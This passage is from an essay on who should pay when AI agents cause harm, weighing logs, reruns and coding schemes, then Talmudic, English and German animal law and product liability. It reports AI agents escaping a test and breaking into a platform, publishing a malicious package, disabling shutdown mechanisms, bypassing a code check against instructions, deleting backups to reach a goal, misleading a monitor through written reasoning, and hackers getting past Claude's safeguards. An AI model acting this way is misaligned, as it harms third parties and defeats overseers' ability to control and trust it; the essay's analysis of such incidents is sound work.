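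### Evidence about why a system acted

#### Logs

Logs are the most reliable evidence of what a system did, but the people it harmed often don't have them. Chocron and colleagues point out that a victim sees the damage while the company hosting the model holds the record of its inputs and outputs. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had contained the attack and OpenAI had noticed odd activity in its test, but the source became clear only when the two companies connected their investigations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public incident reports also usually leave out an agent's written reasoning and browser history, which investigators may need to find the cause.

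#### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning as they work. In July, Anthropic relied heavily on this text when it judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and two alignment problems. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed on the basis of what Claude had written.

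By then, Anthropic had studied the incidents more thoroughly, using several methods. One compared Mythos 5 with fresh copies of itself. During the incident, the model clearly described what it was seeing as a sign of the real internet in only 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed the same outputs to separate copies, one at a time and without the history, the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. The model could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently once it was committed to a plan.

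Asking a model questions has similar problems. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note the operators would not read. Written reasoning can also mislead other AI systems. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

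#### Repeated runs

An investigator can restart a model from a point before the harm, change one thing and see whether it acts differently, without relying on the model's account of itself. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of runs with or without the signs. Only telling it outright that the target was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

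Repeated runs can also rule out an alarming motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten worrying cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. For example, some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking had to submit code, but a check blocked the submission because of many existing errors. In 13% of runs, the model disobeyed its instructions and bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors. The researchers suspected that it was avoiding work. They predicted that it would bypass the check less often if there were fewer errors to fix, and it did. They also gave it chances to hide what it had done, but it did not take them.

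These experiments have limits. Other AI models often have to simulate the websites and programs involved, and a model restarted halfway through bad behaviour may simply continue it. Investigators also need the original model, files and message history, which may no longer exist.

#### Interpretability tools

Anthropic used an interpretability tool that turns a model's internal activity into sentences. Mythos 5 explicitly called its surroundings simulated in 234 steps, and in 44 of those (19%) the tool found a signal that the surroundings were real. But the tool's output can include false information, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had unspoken doubts.

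Anthropic trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Repeated runs seem better for sorting harms by source. Whether a harm served a goal depends on what the system would have had reason to do without that goal, and only a rerun can test that directly. Written reasoning still helps researchers decide which rerun to try.

Most of this evidence comes from a company investigating its own models. According to The Decoder, METR, which evaluates AI systems, has called for independent investigations of such incidents, and Anthropic has agreed to let METR examine all four of its own incidents. Earlier, in May 2026, METR used non-public information from four AI companies to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

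### How researchers code cause and intent

Researchers who study hundreds of incidents usually can't rerun them, so they classify each one from press reports and court records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes schemes that classify why an incident happened from schemes that classify the harm. The public AI Incident Database hosts several schemes of each kind because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

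One scheme for classifying causes, Goals, Methods and Failures, uses "goal" to mean the system's purpose, such as recognising faces, rather than what an agent was working towards when it did harm. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022) reports that expert annotators had applied the scheme to 41 incidents, about 12% of the AI Incident Database at the time. They marked slightly more than half of their labels as "potential" rather than "known". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes variation between annotators as a continuing challenge for another scheme, which classifies harms.

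Chocron and colleagues' taxonomy of harm by agents divides incidents by whether the operator wanted the harm. This suits their purpose of tracing agents to their owners, because a malicious operator will try to avoid being traced. But it records the operator's intent rather than the agent's goal. The deleted backups would count as unintentional harm because the firm did not want them gone, even though deleting them served the agent's goal.

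#### Agreement between coders

Researchers test a coding scheme by having people classify the same incidents independently. Two common measures of their agreement, Cohen's κ and Krippendorff's α, correct for matches that would occur by chance. Both equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

Jiao and colleagues tested their scheme on 150 of their 1,331 incidents. Coders agreed more on the type of harm than on the failure behind it. They had particular trouble separating improper use from malicious use, a distinction that depends on intent. *Whose Risks Count?*, the study of 1,901 incidents, mostly used two Claude models as coders. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) had three people attach descriptive tags to security incidents and measured how much their tags overlapped, without correcting for chance.

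| Study | Coders and sample | What they coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | People, 150 incidents | Type of harm | α = 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | People, 150 incidents | Main failure | α = 0.67 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Two AI models, 10% sample | Type of risk | κ = 0.88–0.90 |
| *Whose Risks Count?* | Two AI models, 10% sample | Where the harm first arose | κ = 0.73–0.80 |
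| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Three people, 5 incidents | Descriptive tags | Mean overlap 0.71 |

In the study of 1,901 incidents, one of the models also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents, with a κ of 0.92 across all labels. There are separate agreement figures for the type of risk, the parties involved and where the harm arose, but none for the label for intended use or misuse, which is the closest to intent.

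Coders can agree closely on the type of risk without knowing why a system acted. The instructions in *Whose Risks Count?* give "an agent deleting files" as an example of a lack of capability or robustness, and a different category covers systems that act against their users' intent in pursuit of an objective. Coders who followed the example would all put the deleted backups under lack of capability, although the agent deleted them to reach its goal.

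#### What low agreement would mean in court

By convention, researchers draw firm conclusions only when α is above 0.80, and Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional. The formula is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose that two people sorted incidents into the three sources, and would disagree on 60% of them by chance. With an α of 0.67, they would disagree on 0.33 × 60%, or about 20%.

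If a victim's compensation depended on the source of the harm, the result in one incident out of five would then depend on who did the sorting. The true figure could be higher or lower, because nobody seems to have measured how often people agree when sorting incidents among these three sources. Judges would see more evidence than researchers who rely on press reports. But researchers can settle disagreements by discussion, while each side in a lawsuit would benefit financially from a different answer.

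When the evidence is poor, a court still has to decide, and it usually rules against the side that had to prove the point. Lemkin would probably lose if he had to prove that Replit's agent deleted his database in pursuit of a goal, but Replit might lose on the same evidence if it had to prove that the agent wasn't pursuing one.

Even if coders agreed perfectly, they could still be wrong. Two coders who read Anthropic's July report might well have agreed that the research model tended to stop when it recognised a real target, but the replays later showed that it usually carried on.

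## Treating those who run AI systems as animal keepers

Investigators often can't establish why an AI system caused harm, but a court still has to decide who pays. Several writers have considered extending animal law to robots and AI agents to help courts decide. They disagree about which animal, or which other kind of property, an AI system resembles, and about who should count as its keeper.

### Robots as domesticated animals

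In an early proposal of this kind, *Robots as Animals* (2009), Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu suggested that the law treat semi-autonomous robots much as it treats domesticated animals. Like a dog, a delivery robot moves around without an order for every step, but it has no money or legal duties, so a person has to be responsible for it.

The choice of domesticated animals as the comparison affects when an owner is liable. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian after a year without trouble. Under the common-law rules, if the robot is treated like a dog, the pedestrian has to prove that the owner was careless, because the owner knew of no dangerous tendency. If it is treated like a tiger, the owner has to pay however careful he was.

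### A new Animals Act for AI agents

Joshua Krook's proposal in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* concerns AI agents whose acts would be crimes if a person did them. In one example, a user tells an agent to make lots of money, and the agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires people online to do the physical work. The user never wanted a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people the agent hired may not have known what they were helping with.

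As one remedy, Krook considers a new law, adapted from the Animals Act 1971, that would treat an AI agent's user as its keeper. Users would be strictly liable if they knew that their agent was the equivalent of a dangerous species, for example because it had known criminal tendencies, had no safeguards, or was an open model that nobody had tested for dangerous behaviour. Krook doubts that this would cover every case, because if misalignment is random and sporadic, an agent may first cause harm without any warning to its user.

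This doubt comes partly from combining two separate rules in the Act. The keeper's knowledge matters only for animals that do not belong to a dangerous species. If Parliament classed untested open models as a dangerous species, their users would have to pay for even the first harm, however random it was.

For all other agents, random misalignment is a bigger problem than Krook suggests. The Act does not make keepers strictly liable for dangers that are normal for a species and always present, like the weight of a cow. If every agent on the market deleted an unrelated folder once in 100,000 tasks, with no pattern to the failures, even a user who knew the exact rate would not be strictly liable.

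The Act can apply even when no animal has escaped, as when a docile horse reared and fell on its rider. Krook presents it as a law about animals that escape, but its wider scope helps the proposal, because many agents do harm where their users put them. For example, the agent that deleted another team's backups to cut storage costs never left the firm's own servers.

A harder problem is that the Act makes keepers pay compensation, while Krook is trying to fill a gap in criminal law. A user can insure against repaying the victims of a pyramid scheme, but convicting that user of a crime they had no warning of would need a stronger justification than animal law provides.

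### Ox, pit, fire or servant?

Rabbinic writers can compare AI to more than animals. According to Jewish Vues, the Talmud's ox stands for all of a person's animals, the pit for stationary property that does damage, and fire for property that moves. AI resembles an animal because it makes choices, a pit because it is code sitting on a computer, and fire because it may be able to spread from one computer to another. It also resembles a human servant because it is intelligent.

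The choice of category matters because each has its own exemptions. Someone who digs a pit pays for injuries to people and animals but not for damage to equipment, since the verse mentions only an ox or a donkey falling in. Someone who lights a fire pays for things that were in view but not things that were covered. Jewish Vues suggests financial records may count as covered.

The table applies these rules to three kinds of harm.

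| If AI is like | Injured pedestrian | Wrecked car | Deleted financial records |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ox | Depends on the kind of damage and the place | Depends on the kind of damage and the place | Depends on the kind of damage and the place |
| A pit | Owner pays | Owner does not pay | Owner does not pay |
| A fire | Owner pays | Owner pays | Owner probably does not pay |
| A servant | Owner does not pay | Owner does not pay | Owner does not pay |

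A victim whose records are deleted therefore has a good chance of payment only if AI is treated as an ox. It is hard to see why this should be so, since a firm that loses its accounts loses just as much whether they were on a screen or in a locked database.

Jewish Vues cites a book by Rav Shaul Moshe Alter, which gives two possible grounds for making someone pay for deliberately releasing a computer virus. The virus may count as fire, because it does its damage somewhere other than where it started, or as a movable pit. Both comparisons suit a virus that copies itself wherever it can, but they fit less well for an AI agent that picks its own targets and changes its plan when something blocks it.

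#### The servant who could ruin his master

The rule about servants goes back to an argument between two ancient Jewish sects, which Grossman (2024) discusses in *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology*. The Sadducees complained that the Pharisees made a man pay for damage by his ox or donkey but not by his slaves. They argued that he should be more liable for his slaves, because he has to see that they keep the commandments and has no such duty towards his ox. The Pharisees replied that slaves have intelligence, so a slave whose master angered him could burn somebody's grain to make the master pay for it. The Gemara gives the same reason at page 4a of Bava Kamma.

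Grossman suggests that this reasoning could also exempt the owner of an AI with general intelligence, since the AI might do damage to punish its owner. Maimonides adds that an owner is incapable of guarding his slaves. This second reason fits most current AI agents poorly, because their users can take away their permissions or switch them off. It would better fit a system that could evade its owner's controls, but a law that exempted owners for this reason would excuse the owners of the most dangerous systems.

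Current agents sometimes act as if they held grudges. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes one that wrote and published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. But there is no sign that the agent was trying to bankrupt its owner, which is the abuse that worried the Pharisees, so exempting the owner would only deprive the programmer of a claim.

A servant also has to pay for the damage himself once he is free. An AI system won't later become liable in this way, so exempting its owner could leave the victim with nobody to sue.

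Later rabbis disagreed about where the exemption comes from. According to Jewish Vues, Rav Meir Auerbach, a nineteenth-century authority, thought the Torah requires masters to pay and the rabbis later exempted them to prevent mischief. If so, the exemption presumably does not extend to AI, and owners have to pay. Rav Avraham Karelitz, in the twentieth century, thought the Torah had never required masters to pay. On that view, the owner of an AI similar enough to a servant would be exempt too.

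Grossman raises a policy argument against the exemption. Without liability, nobody has an incentive to design and use AI safely. There are precedents for creating liability for practical reasons. Some authorities explain one category of liability for indirect damage as a penalty that the rabbis imposed because such damage was common. But others refuse to extend that penalty beyond the cases in the Talmud, and they would probably object to a new one for AI.

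### Human responsibility

Daniel Nevins reaches a firmer conclusion in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines* (2019), a ruling that the Conservative movement's committee on Jewish law approved by 18 votes to none. He starts from the Talmudic rule that nobody can appoint an agent to do wrong. If Reuben tells Simon to steal an ox and Simon does it, Simon is liable, because he should have obeyed God instead.

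The rabbis asked whether this rule could protect the owner of a courtyard, since a courtyard can acquire property for its owner, much as an agent can. Ravina said the rule applies only if the agent has legal obligations of its own, and Rav Sama said it applies only if the agent could have refused. A courtyard meets neither condition, so its owner is liable. Nevins thinks the same is true of AI and concludes that liability stays with "the person, not the machine".

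Rav Sama's condition is less clear-cut than it was in 2019, because current models often refuse harmful requests. But Ravina's condition still supports Nevins, because a model that could have refused and did not has no obligation to pay.

Nevins does not settle which person is liable. Liability should fall on whoever is most responsible for the specific action. That might be the designer, manufacturer, seller or user, and several of them might share it.

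#### Who pays for a self-driving car?

Nevins discusses an article by two Israeli rabbis, Yosef Sprung and Yisrael Meir Malka, who argue that the user of a self-driving car should not have to pay for accidents he could not have anticipated. They rely partly on Nahmanides, a thirteenth-century commentator who, in discussing work on the Sabbath, compared an ox under a yoke to a tool in a craftsman's hands but said that a donkey carrying a load walks by itself. On their argument, a self-driving car is like the donkey because its user chooses only the destination.

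German law makes almost the same distinction as Sprung and Malka but reaches the opposite conclusion. They excuse the user when a machine acts independently, while under German law a horse's keeper is liable as a keeper only when the horse acts by itself. A horse under a rider's direction counts as a tool. One way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish using a machine from keeping it. A robotaxi passenger has no more control over how the vehicle behaves than a bus passenger does, but the company that runs the taxis has chosen to put them on the road.

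Sprung and Malka also argue that there is no liability without fault, and that using a car the authorities consider safe is not a fault. Grossman is unsure about this. According to Nahmanides, a man can be liable for damage he causes when an extraordinary wind blows him off a roof, and it is unclear why the user of a self-driving car should be better off.

Nevins infers from the animal rules that a car's owner might owe half the damages. The accepted view treats half damages for goring as a fine, so an owner who reported the accident might owe nothing. This would encourage owners to come forward, which could help when only they have records of what happened, but the victim would bear the loss. The inference assumes that the accident resembles a first goring. If it resembled ordinary trampling on the victim's land, the owner would owe full damages. Nevins leaves open whether AI-driven machines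 should be classed as innocuous or forewarned at all.

#### The golem

Goltz, Zeleznikow and Dowdeswell (2020), in *From the Tree of Knowledge and the Golem of Prague*, discuss self-driving cars through legends of the golem, an artificial man in Jewish tradition. They conclude from the legends that people may make artificial helpers but must keep control of them. A nineteenth-century rabbi, Gershon Leiner, described a golem without intelligence as "an animal in human form", but Goltz and colleagues do not apply the rules about oxen.

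They oppose giving AI systems legal personhood, mainly because people might lose the habit of making moral choices for themselves. They argue that people and companies should keep legal control of AI systems, and that human beings should take moral responsibility for them. They think existing law can deal with many of the harms, either by treating the system as a defective product or by holding someone responsible for it, as the law does with a child, an animal or an employee.

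But control is a weak basis for making drivers pay. Goltz and colleagues cite an international convention under which a driver must be able to override an automated system or switch it off. A driver who has only half a second to do so has little more control than a passenger. Goltz and colleagues also quote a legal scholar who wonders how to justify holding the driver responsible when the car depends on its manufacturer, its software and outside suppliers of data.

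### Objections to the comparison

#### People design robots

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, in *Why Robots Should Not Be Treated like Animals* (2018), argue that comparing robots to animals is misleading, including about liability. Robots, unlike dogs, are designed by people. If a robot's behaviour comes from its makers' decisions, treating its owner as a keeper could draw attention away from the makers.

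Defenders of the comparison can reply that people have also bred and trained animals for particular behaviours, and that developers don't write out an AI model's behaviour line by line. As Goltz and colleagues explain, machine learning trains a system from the bottom up. Its developers may be as surprised as anyone by what it does.

This reply shows that AI systems can be unpredictable, as animals are, but it does not excuse their developers. Unlike a dog breeder, an AI developer can test a system thousands of times before selling it and then correct more or less every copy overnight. The objection therefore succeeds against any rule that makes the user the only keeper, but it is much weaker against a rule that holds users responsible for how they use an agent and developers responsible for how they built it.

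#### There are several possible keepers

An ox usually has one owner, but an AI agent may have a developer who trained the model, a company that built a product from it and a user who gave it the task. Each of them could blame the others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the developer as a third person in the room, whose standing instructions limit what the agent will do for its user.

Animal law already covers some cases in which more than one person is responsible. Under the Animals Act, an animal's owner and the person in possession of it are both keepers. In the Talmud, someone who borrowed a forewarned ox, believing it was innocuous, split the damages with its owner. A court could likewise let victims recover from any of an AI agent's keepers and leave the keepers to divide the damages among themselves.

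Dividing liability between an AI agent's developer and its user would be harder than dividing it between the owner and borrower of an ox. The owner and borrower control the ox at different times, while the developer and user shape the agent's behaviour at the same time. If a storage agent deleted a firm's backups because the firm's instruction was vague and the model was reckless, neither cause would have been enough alone. Contracts could set each party's share in advance, though a large developer could use them to push most of the cost onto small customers.

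#### There is no stable species

A court can ask what horses normally do because horses hardly change from one century to the next. AI models change within months, and two products built from the same model may behave very differently. A statute that named dangerous models would soon be out of date.

Legislators could define the categories by features instead of names. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* already gives examples of such features, including a lack of safeguards or testing. One difficulty is that users can change an agent's features. A user who removes a model's safeguards, or gives it access to a bank account, turns a fairly safe agent into a dangerous one. It would make sense to hold that user to the stricter rule, even if the developer sold the agent as harmless.

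German law mostly avoids this problem because it makes keepers liable for an animal's unpredictable behaviour without comparing the animal with others of its species. AI systems' lack of a stable species is therefore a serious objection to borrowing the English or American rules, but not to borrowing Germany's general rule.

#### AI systems understand instructions

Rav Yehoshua Falk, a seventeenth-century commentator whom Jewish Vues cites, held that the category of the ox covers only animals because people have intelligence. Unlike an ox, a language model can read a rule, explain it and still break it, so it seems more like a disobedient employee than a straying animal.

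But this ability also makes an agent easier to control. Its user may only have to write an instruction, while an ox's owner has to build a fence. When Anthropic replayed Claude Opus 4.7's attack on a real company, a message from the operator forbidding access was enough to stop the attack. A user who could have prevented the harm so easily has less excuse than a farmer. Some agents do break clear instructions, though, and a user who gave them should be able to point this out when the keepers divide the cost of the harm.

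A passage in the Mekhilta, an early rabbinic commentary, suggests a test for whether an agent's understanding should excuse its keeper. As Nevins reports, a man who hands his sheep to a competent person is exempt if the sheep graze in someone else's field. If he hands them to a small child, he remains liable, because the child cannot take over the responsibility. By this test, a firm that sets one AI agent to supervise another probably remains liable too, because the supervising agent cannot be held responsible for the result, even if it understands its instructions perfectly.

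### The arena ox

The arena ox may be the best comparison for an AI system that people have induced to do harm. Under the Mishna, such an ox is not put to death even if it kills someone, because others made it gore. In the Gemara, Rav holds that the ox may still be sacrificed because it acted under compulsion, while Shmuel disagrees because someone has used it to commit a sin.

People who make an ox fight are still responsible even if the ox is spared. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes hackers who got round the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and used it to attack thirty targets, a few of them successfully. These hackers are comparable to the people who made the ox fight. English criminal law takes a similar approach to human go-betweens. In an old case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child without knowing it was poisoned. The child died, and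 the husband was guilty of murder but the wife was not.

Jewish law can be more lenient toward someone who incites an animal. According to Nevins, setting a dog on an enemy is forbidden, but the law does not treat the person as the direct cause of the bite, because the dog directs itself. But a person who pushes an animal into damaging a neighbour's field is fully liable. If prompting an AI agent were treated like inciting a dog, hackers could escape liability by leaving the details of the attack to the agent. It would be better to treat a deliberate instruction to do harm as a push, no matter how much of the plan the agent worked out itself.

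Prompting and training also call for different treatment of the model. A prompt affects one conversation, so there may be little reason to withdraw a model from everyone because one user misled it. Krook similarly argues that punishing a single running copy of an AI system achieves nothing if the user can open a new chat, while punishing the whole model also affects copies that did nothing wrong.

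Training has lasting effects. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, for example, it also misbehaved on unrelated subjects. Such a model is no more to blame than the arena ox, but its developer should still take it out of service or retrain it. This is closer to Shmuel's view that an ox can be innocent and still unfit for use.

The comparison is weaker when nobody wanted the harm. Arena trainers meant their oxen to gore, but a developer who rewards a model for finishing tasks does not mean it to delete backups, and the firm that asked its agent to lower storage costs did not intend that either. The firm set the agent to work on the disks but did not direct it at another team's files, which is more like letting an ox wander near a field than driving it into the field.

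Anthropic's cybersecurity tests are the closest case to the Mishna's ox in the arena. The models were instructed to attack, but that only partly excuses them, since they also discounted evidence that their targets were real. But Anthropic set up the tests, and its configuration error let the models reach those targets, so the Mishna's reason for sparing the ox would be a reason for making Anthropic pay.

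## Should liability depend on the source of the harm?

Under the Talmud's rules, what an owner pays depends partly on whether his ox gored, ate or trampled. A similar rule for AI would charge keepers different amounts for goal-pursuit, side-effect and abnormal harm. The most promising argument for it concerns prevention:

1. Harms from different sources differ in how foreseeable they are.
2. The foreseeability of a harm determines who can prevent it most cheaply.
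3. Whoever could have prevented a harm most cheaply should pay for it.
4. Courts can establish the source of a harm afterwards.
5. So who pays, and how much, should depend on the source.

Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic analysis of tort law, originated the idea that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should pay for it. Suppose a firm could prevent a £1,000 loss for £10, while the victim could prevent it only for £100. Making the firm pay for the loss gives it a reason to spend the £10.

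### Maimonides on guarding against damage

Maimonides explained the ox rules in terms of prevention centuries before Calabresi. In *Guide for the Perplexed* III:40, translated in CCEL's *Fifth Class, Compensation for Injury*, he says that people are responsible for damage by their property as far as they can prevent it. An owner pays nothing when his ox eats or tramples in a public place, because he can't prevent such damage there, the damage is not very large, and people who leave their goods in the road are careless themselves. But he can guard against goring anywhere, while passers-by can do little to protect themselves, so he has to pay wherever it happens.

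Maimonides explains the killing of an ox that has killed a person as a fine on its owner, not a punishment for the animal. He says that most people fear losing their property as much as losing their lives, and some fear it more, so the threat of losing the ox makes owners careful.

These reasons connect liability with the ability to prevent harm, but not with foreseeability. The owner pays nothing when his ox tramples things in the street, although everybody expects it to, and he pays half for a first goring even though it may surprise him. Maimonides also gives no reason in this chapter for halving the payment when the ox has no record of goring. If an owner can guard his ox everywhere, having to pay the full amount would give him a stronger reason to do so.

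In *Maimonides and Contemporary Tort Theory* (2020), Sinai and Shmueli compare Maimonides' test for liability with Calabresi's, and discuss the goring ox as a case of splitting liability between the wrongdoer and the injured party. Calabresi comments on Maimonides in a chapter of the same book and, according to a summary of the chapter, finds that much in Maimonides anticipated his own work. In *Calabresi's and Maimonides's Tort Law Theories* (2024), Sinai and Shmueli sketch a modern model of "differential" liability that draws on both.

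Splitting a loss makes sense when both sides could have taken precautions. A farmer who can recover only half the value of his ox has a reason to keep it away from unfamiliar oxen. The firm that lost its contracts folder could have kept a backup. But if the folder had belonged to a client who didn't know an agent was working on the firm's disks, making the client bear half the loss would have done little to prevent such losses.

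### Foreseeable harm and preventable harm

The source of a harm does not reliably show how foreseeable it was. An agent told to free disk space has an obvious reason to delete things, so the deleted backups were fairly predictable. The slow database was too, although it was a side effect. It was much harder to predict that fifteen outside systems would install the malicious package Claude Mythos 5 published for a fictional company. Abnormal harm is unexpected relative to some baseline, but a developer whose model handles millions of tasks a day can expect even very rare failures to happen regularly.

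People can also prevent a harm without foreseeing it. Tighter deletion rights would have saved both the backups and the contracts, even if nobody had predicted either deletion. Foresight does make some precautions easier, since an engineer who knows that the agent deletes folders marked "old" can rename them.

Rachum-Twaig argues in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* that manufacturers who cannot foresee what their systems will do are not necessarily better placed than others to assess the risks, and that strict liability could burden them excessively. This argument is convincing about precautions aimed at one particular failure, but less so about limits on permissions, backup copies and staged releases, which work against failures that nobody has thought of.

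### Who could prove the source?

Even Anthropic, which had the models and the logs, revised its account of its own cybersecurity incidents within two months. An outside victim would usually have much less evidence. If keepers paid half as much for abnormal harm as for other harm, they would also have a strong reason to call every harm abnormal.

If liability were lower for abnormal behaviour, developers could often make a plausible case that a model had behaved abnormally by choosing their own published specification as the baseline. The victim might answer that the model usually does the same thing in reruns, but only someone with access to the model could check. A court could reduce the problem by fixing one baseline in advance. The specification would be a bad choice, because a developer could then lower its liability just by promising good behaviour.

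If keepers had to pay the most for goal-pursuit harm, victims seeking that payment would have to prove what goal the system was pursuing, and keepers would have a reason not to store the written reasoning that might show it.

### The victim's loss

The simplest objection to lower liability for side effects is that a client who loses £100,000 of records is no better off if the agent destroyed them by accident. This objection needs some care, because negligence law also leaves many victims uncompensated, however large their losses.

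A negligence rule at least makes payment depend on something the defendant could have done differently. A firm that pays only when it was careless has a reason to be careful. A firm that uses somebody else's model has no comparable control over whether the model's next failure will come from pursuing a goal.

Developers have some control over what a model pursues, because training affects it. A higher charge for goal-pursuit harm might lead them to reward models less for finishing tasks by any means. Such harm may also be more worrying, because a system pursuing a particular result may look for a way round the next safeguard, whereas a system that knocked something over by accident has no goal that would lead it to do so again. This is probably the best case for treating the sources differently, but it supports only an extra charge on developers for goal-pursuit harm, not a discount for anyone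 else.

### Product law is stricter about deviations

Product liability law already distinguishes between behaviour that departs from a design and behaviour that follows from it. As Shrestha explains, a product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, even if the manufacturer took all possible care. A jammed steering wheel in one car is an example. A product has a *design defect* if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks. All products of that design share the defect. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable risk.

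Victims can win compensation more easily when a product deviates from its design. They only have to compare the product with the manufacturer's own plans, whereas a victim who challenges the design itself has to show that a better one was available. Under the Talmud's majority view, abnormal behaviour instead reduces liability, and an owner pays only half the damages when his ox first behaves out of character.

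The difference makes sense given what each defendant knows and controls. A car manufacturer chose the design, can inspect every car, and knows roughly how many faulty ones get through. It can include the cost of those faults in the price. Justice Traynor's influential 1944 opinion in favour of strict liability, which Shrestha quotes, also emphasised that manufacturers know buyers will use their products without inspecting them. The owner of an ox did not design it, usually has no figures on how often oxen gore and, on Rav Huna's view, had no reason to expect the attack.

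Whether liability for abnormal harm should be higher or lower would therefore depend on who the defendant is, and not on foreseeability alone. An AI developer is more like the car manufacturer, because it trained the model and can count failures across all its customers, while a firm that rents the model is more like the owner of the ox.

It is not clear whether a misbehaving model has a design defect or a manufacturing defect. If every copy has the same small chance of wiping an unrelated folder, this looks like a design defect. But the deletion also departs from what the developer intended, as a manufacturing defect does. A victim would prefer to call it a manufacturing defect, while the developer would have a reason to argue that the behaviour was typical of the model. If courts compare copies with each other, only unusual faults, such as a corrupted copy of the weights, would count as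 manufacturing defects. Disputes over harms from goal pursuit, side effects and abnormal behaviour would then mostly be about design.

### Two ways to rescue a source-based rule

The law could address the problem of proof by putting the burden on the keeper, as German law already does for working animals. An AI keeper could owe the full amount unless it proved that the harm was abnormal relative to a baseline fixed in advance. This would encourage keepers to store logs, and a missing log would no longer weaken the victim's case.

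But when the evidence is unclear, such a rule gives the same result as strict liability. Evidence good enough to earn the discount will usually come from companies that can afford hundreds of reruns and the experts to explain them, so small firms would pay in full for the same failures.

A better approach is to let the victim recover the whole loss from any of the agent's keepers, such as its developer or the firm using it, and to use the source of the harm only to divide the payment among them. For example, if the agent wiped a client's folder for no reason connected with its task, the developer might bear 80% of the cost. If it deleted the folder because the firm told it to cut storage costs immediately and gave it access to every drive, the firm might bear most of the cost.

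A mistake about the source would then change how much each company pays, but the client would still have the full £100,000. The two companies can agree in advance on what logs to keep. For harms involving AI, the Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress adopt *joint and several liability*, which lets a victim collect everything from any one of the liable parties. It also suggests considering some limits on powerful developers using contracts to pass their responsibility to others.

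This reply concedes that the source of the harm should not decide what the victim receives. I think that concession is right, but it means the source makes no difference to liability when there is only one keeper, as when a developer runs its own agent.

### One loss under three rules

Suppose a firm stores archives for clients, and each year there is a 2% chance that its AI agent will wipe an archive, costing the client £100,000. Everyone agrees that this would be harm from abnormal behaviour. For £900 a year, the firm can limit the agent's deletion rights, which cuts the chance to 0.5%. For another £800 a year, it can also require an employee to approve every deletion, which cuts the chance to 0.1%.

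The limits are worth their £900 cost because they prevent an average of £1,500 in losses a year. Adding the approvals would cost £800 and prevent only another £400 in losses, so they are not worth adding.

The source-based rule in this example follows the Talmud and makes the firm pay half the damages for abnormal harm. Under negligence, the firm pays if it skipped a precaution that was worth its cost. It is therefore liable if it does not limit the agent's rights, but not if it skips the approvals. Under strict liability, it always pays in full. The table shows the cost of the precautions plus the damages the firm can expect to pay in an average year.

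| Precautions | Clients' expected loss | Firm's cost: source-based rule | Firm's cost: negligence | Firm's cost: strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £2,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Limited rights | £500 | £1,150 | £900 | £1,400 |
| Limited rights and approvals | £100 | £1,750 | £1,700 | £1,800 |

Under negligence and strict liability, the firm does best by limiting the agent's rights. Under the source-based rule, it saves £150 a year by leaving those rights unrestricted, even though this costs its clients an extra £1,500 before compensation. If an archive is lost, the client receives £50,000. It would receive £100,000 under strict liability and nothing under negligence, because under negligence the firm would have taken the worthwhile precaution.

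The discount would also last an average of 150 years, until a third incident made the firm's agent forewarned, unless the law also counted incidents at other firms. The payment would double if a court were persuaded that the agent had wiped the archive to reach its goal, so the two sides would have £50,000 to fight over before anyone discussed whether the firm had been careful.

The firm would take the same precautions here under negligence and strict liability, but the liability rule affects whether it uses the agent at all. Suppose the agent saves the firm £1,200 a year. With limited rights, it costs £900 in precautions and £500 in expected losses, a total of £1,400, which is more than it saves. The firm would stop using it under strict liability but keep it under negligence, because its clients would then bear the £500.

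A weakness of strict liability is that full compensation would give clients little reason to prevent the loss themselves, even if each could do so by keeping a copy for £50 a year. Half damages would give them more reason to keep copies, but so would reducing compensation for careless victims, which a court could do without knowing why the agent acted.

The model's developer might be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than the firms that use it. Suppose that 10,000 firms use the same model, and that for £1 million a year its developer could cut the chance of a wiped archive from 2% to 0.4%. That would cost £100 per firm and prevent £1,600 in expected losses for each. A firm would then have no good reason to spend £900 on limits, since its remaining expected loss would be only £400. In that case, making the developer liable would do more good than correctly classifying each deletion by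 its source.

### Proposals for AI

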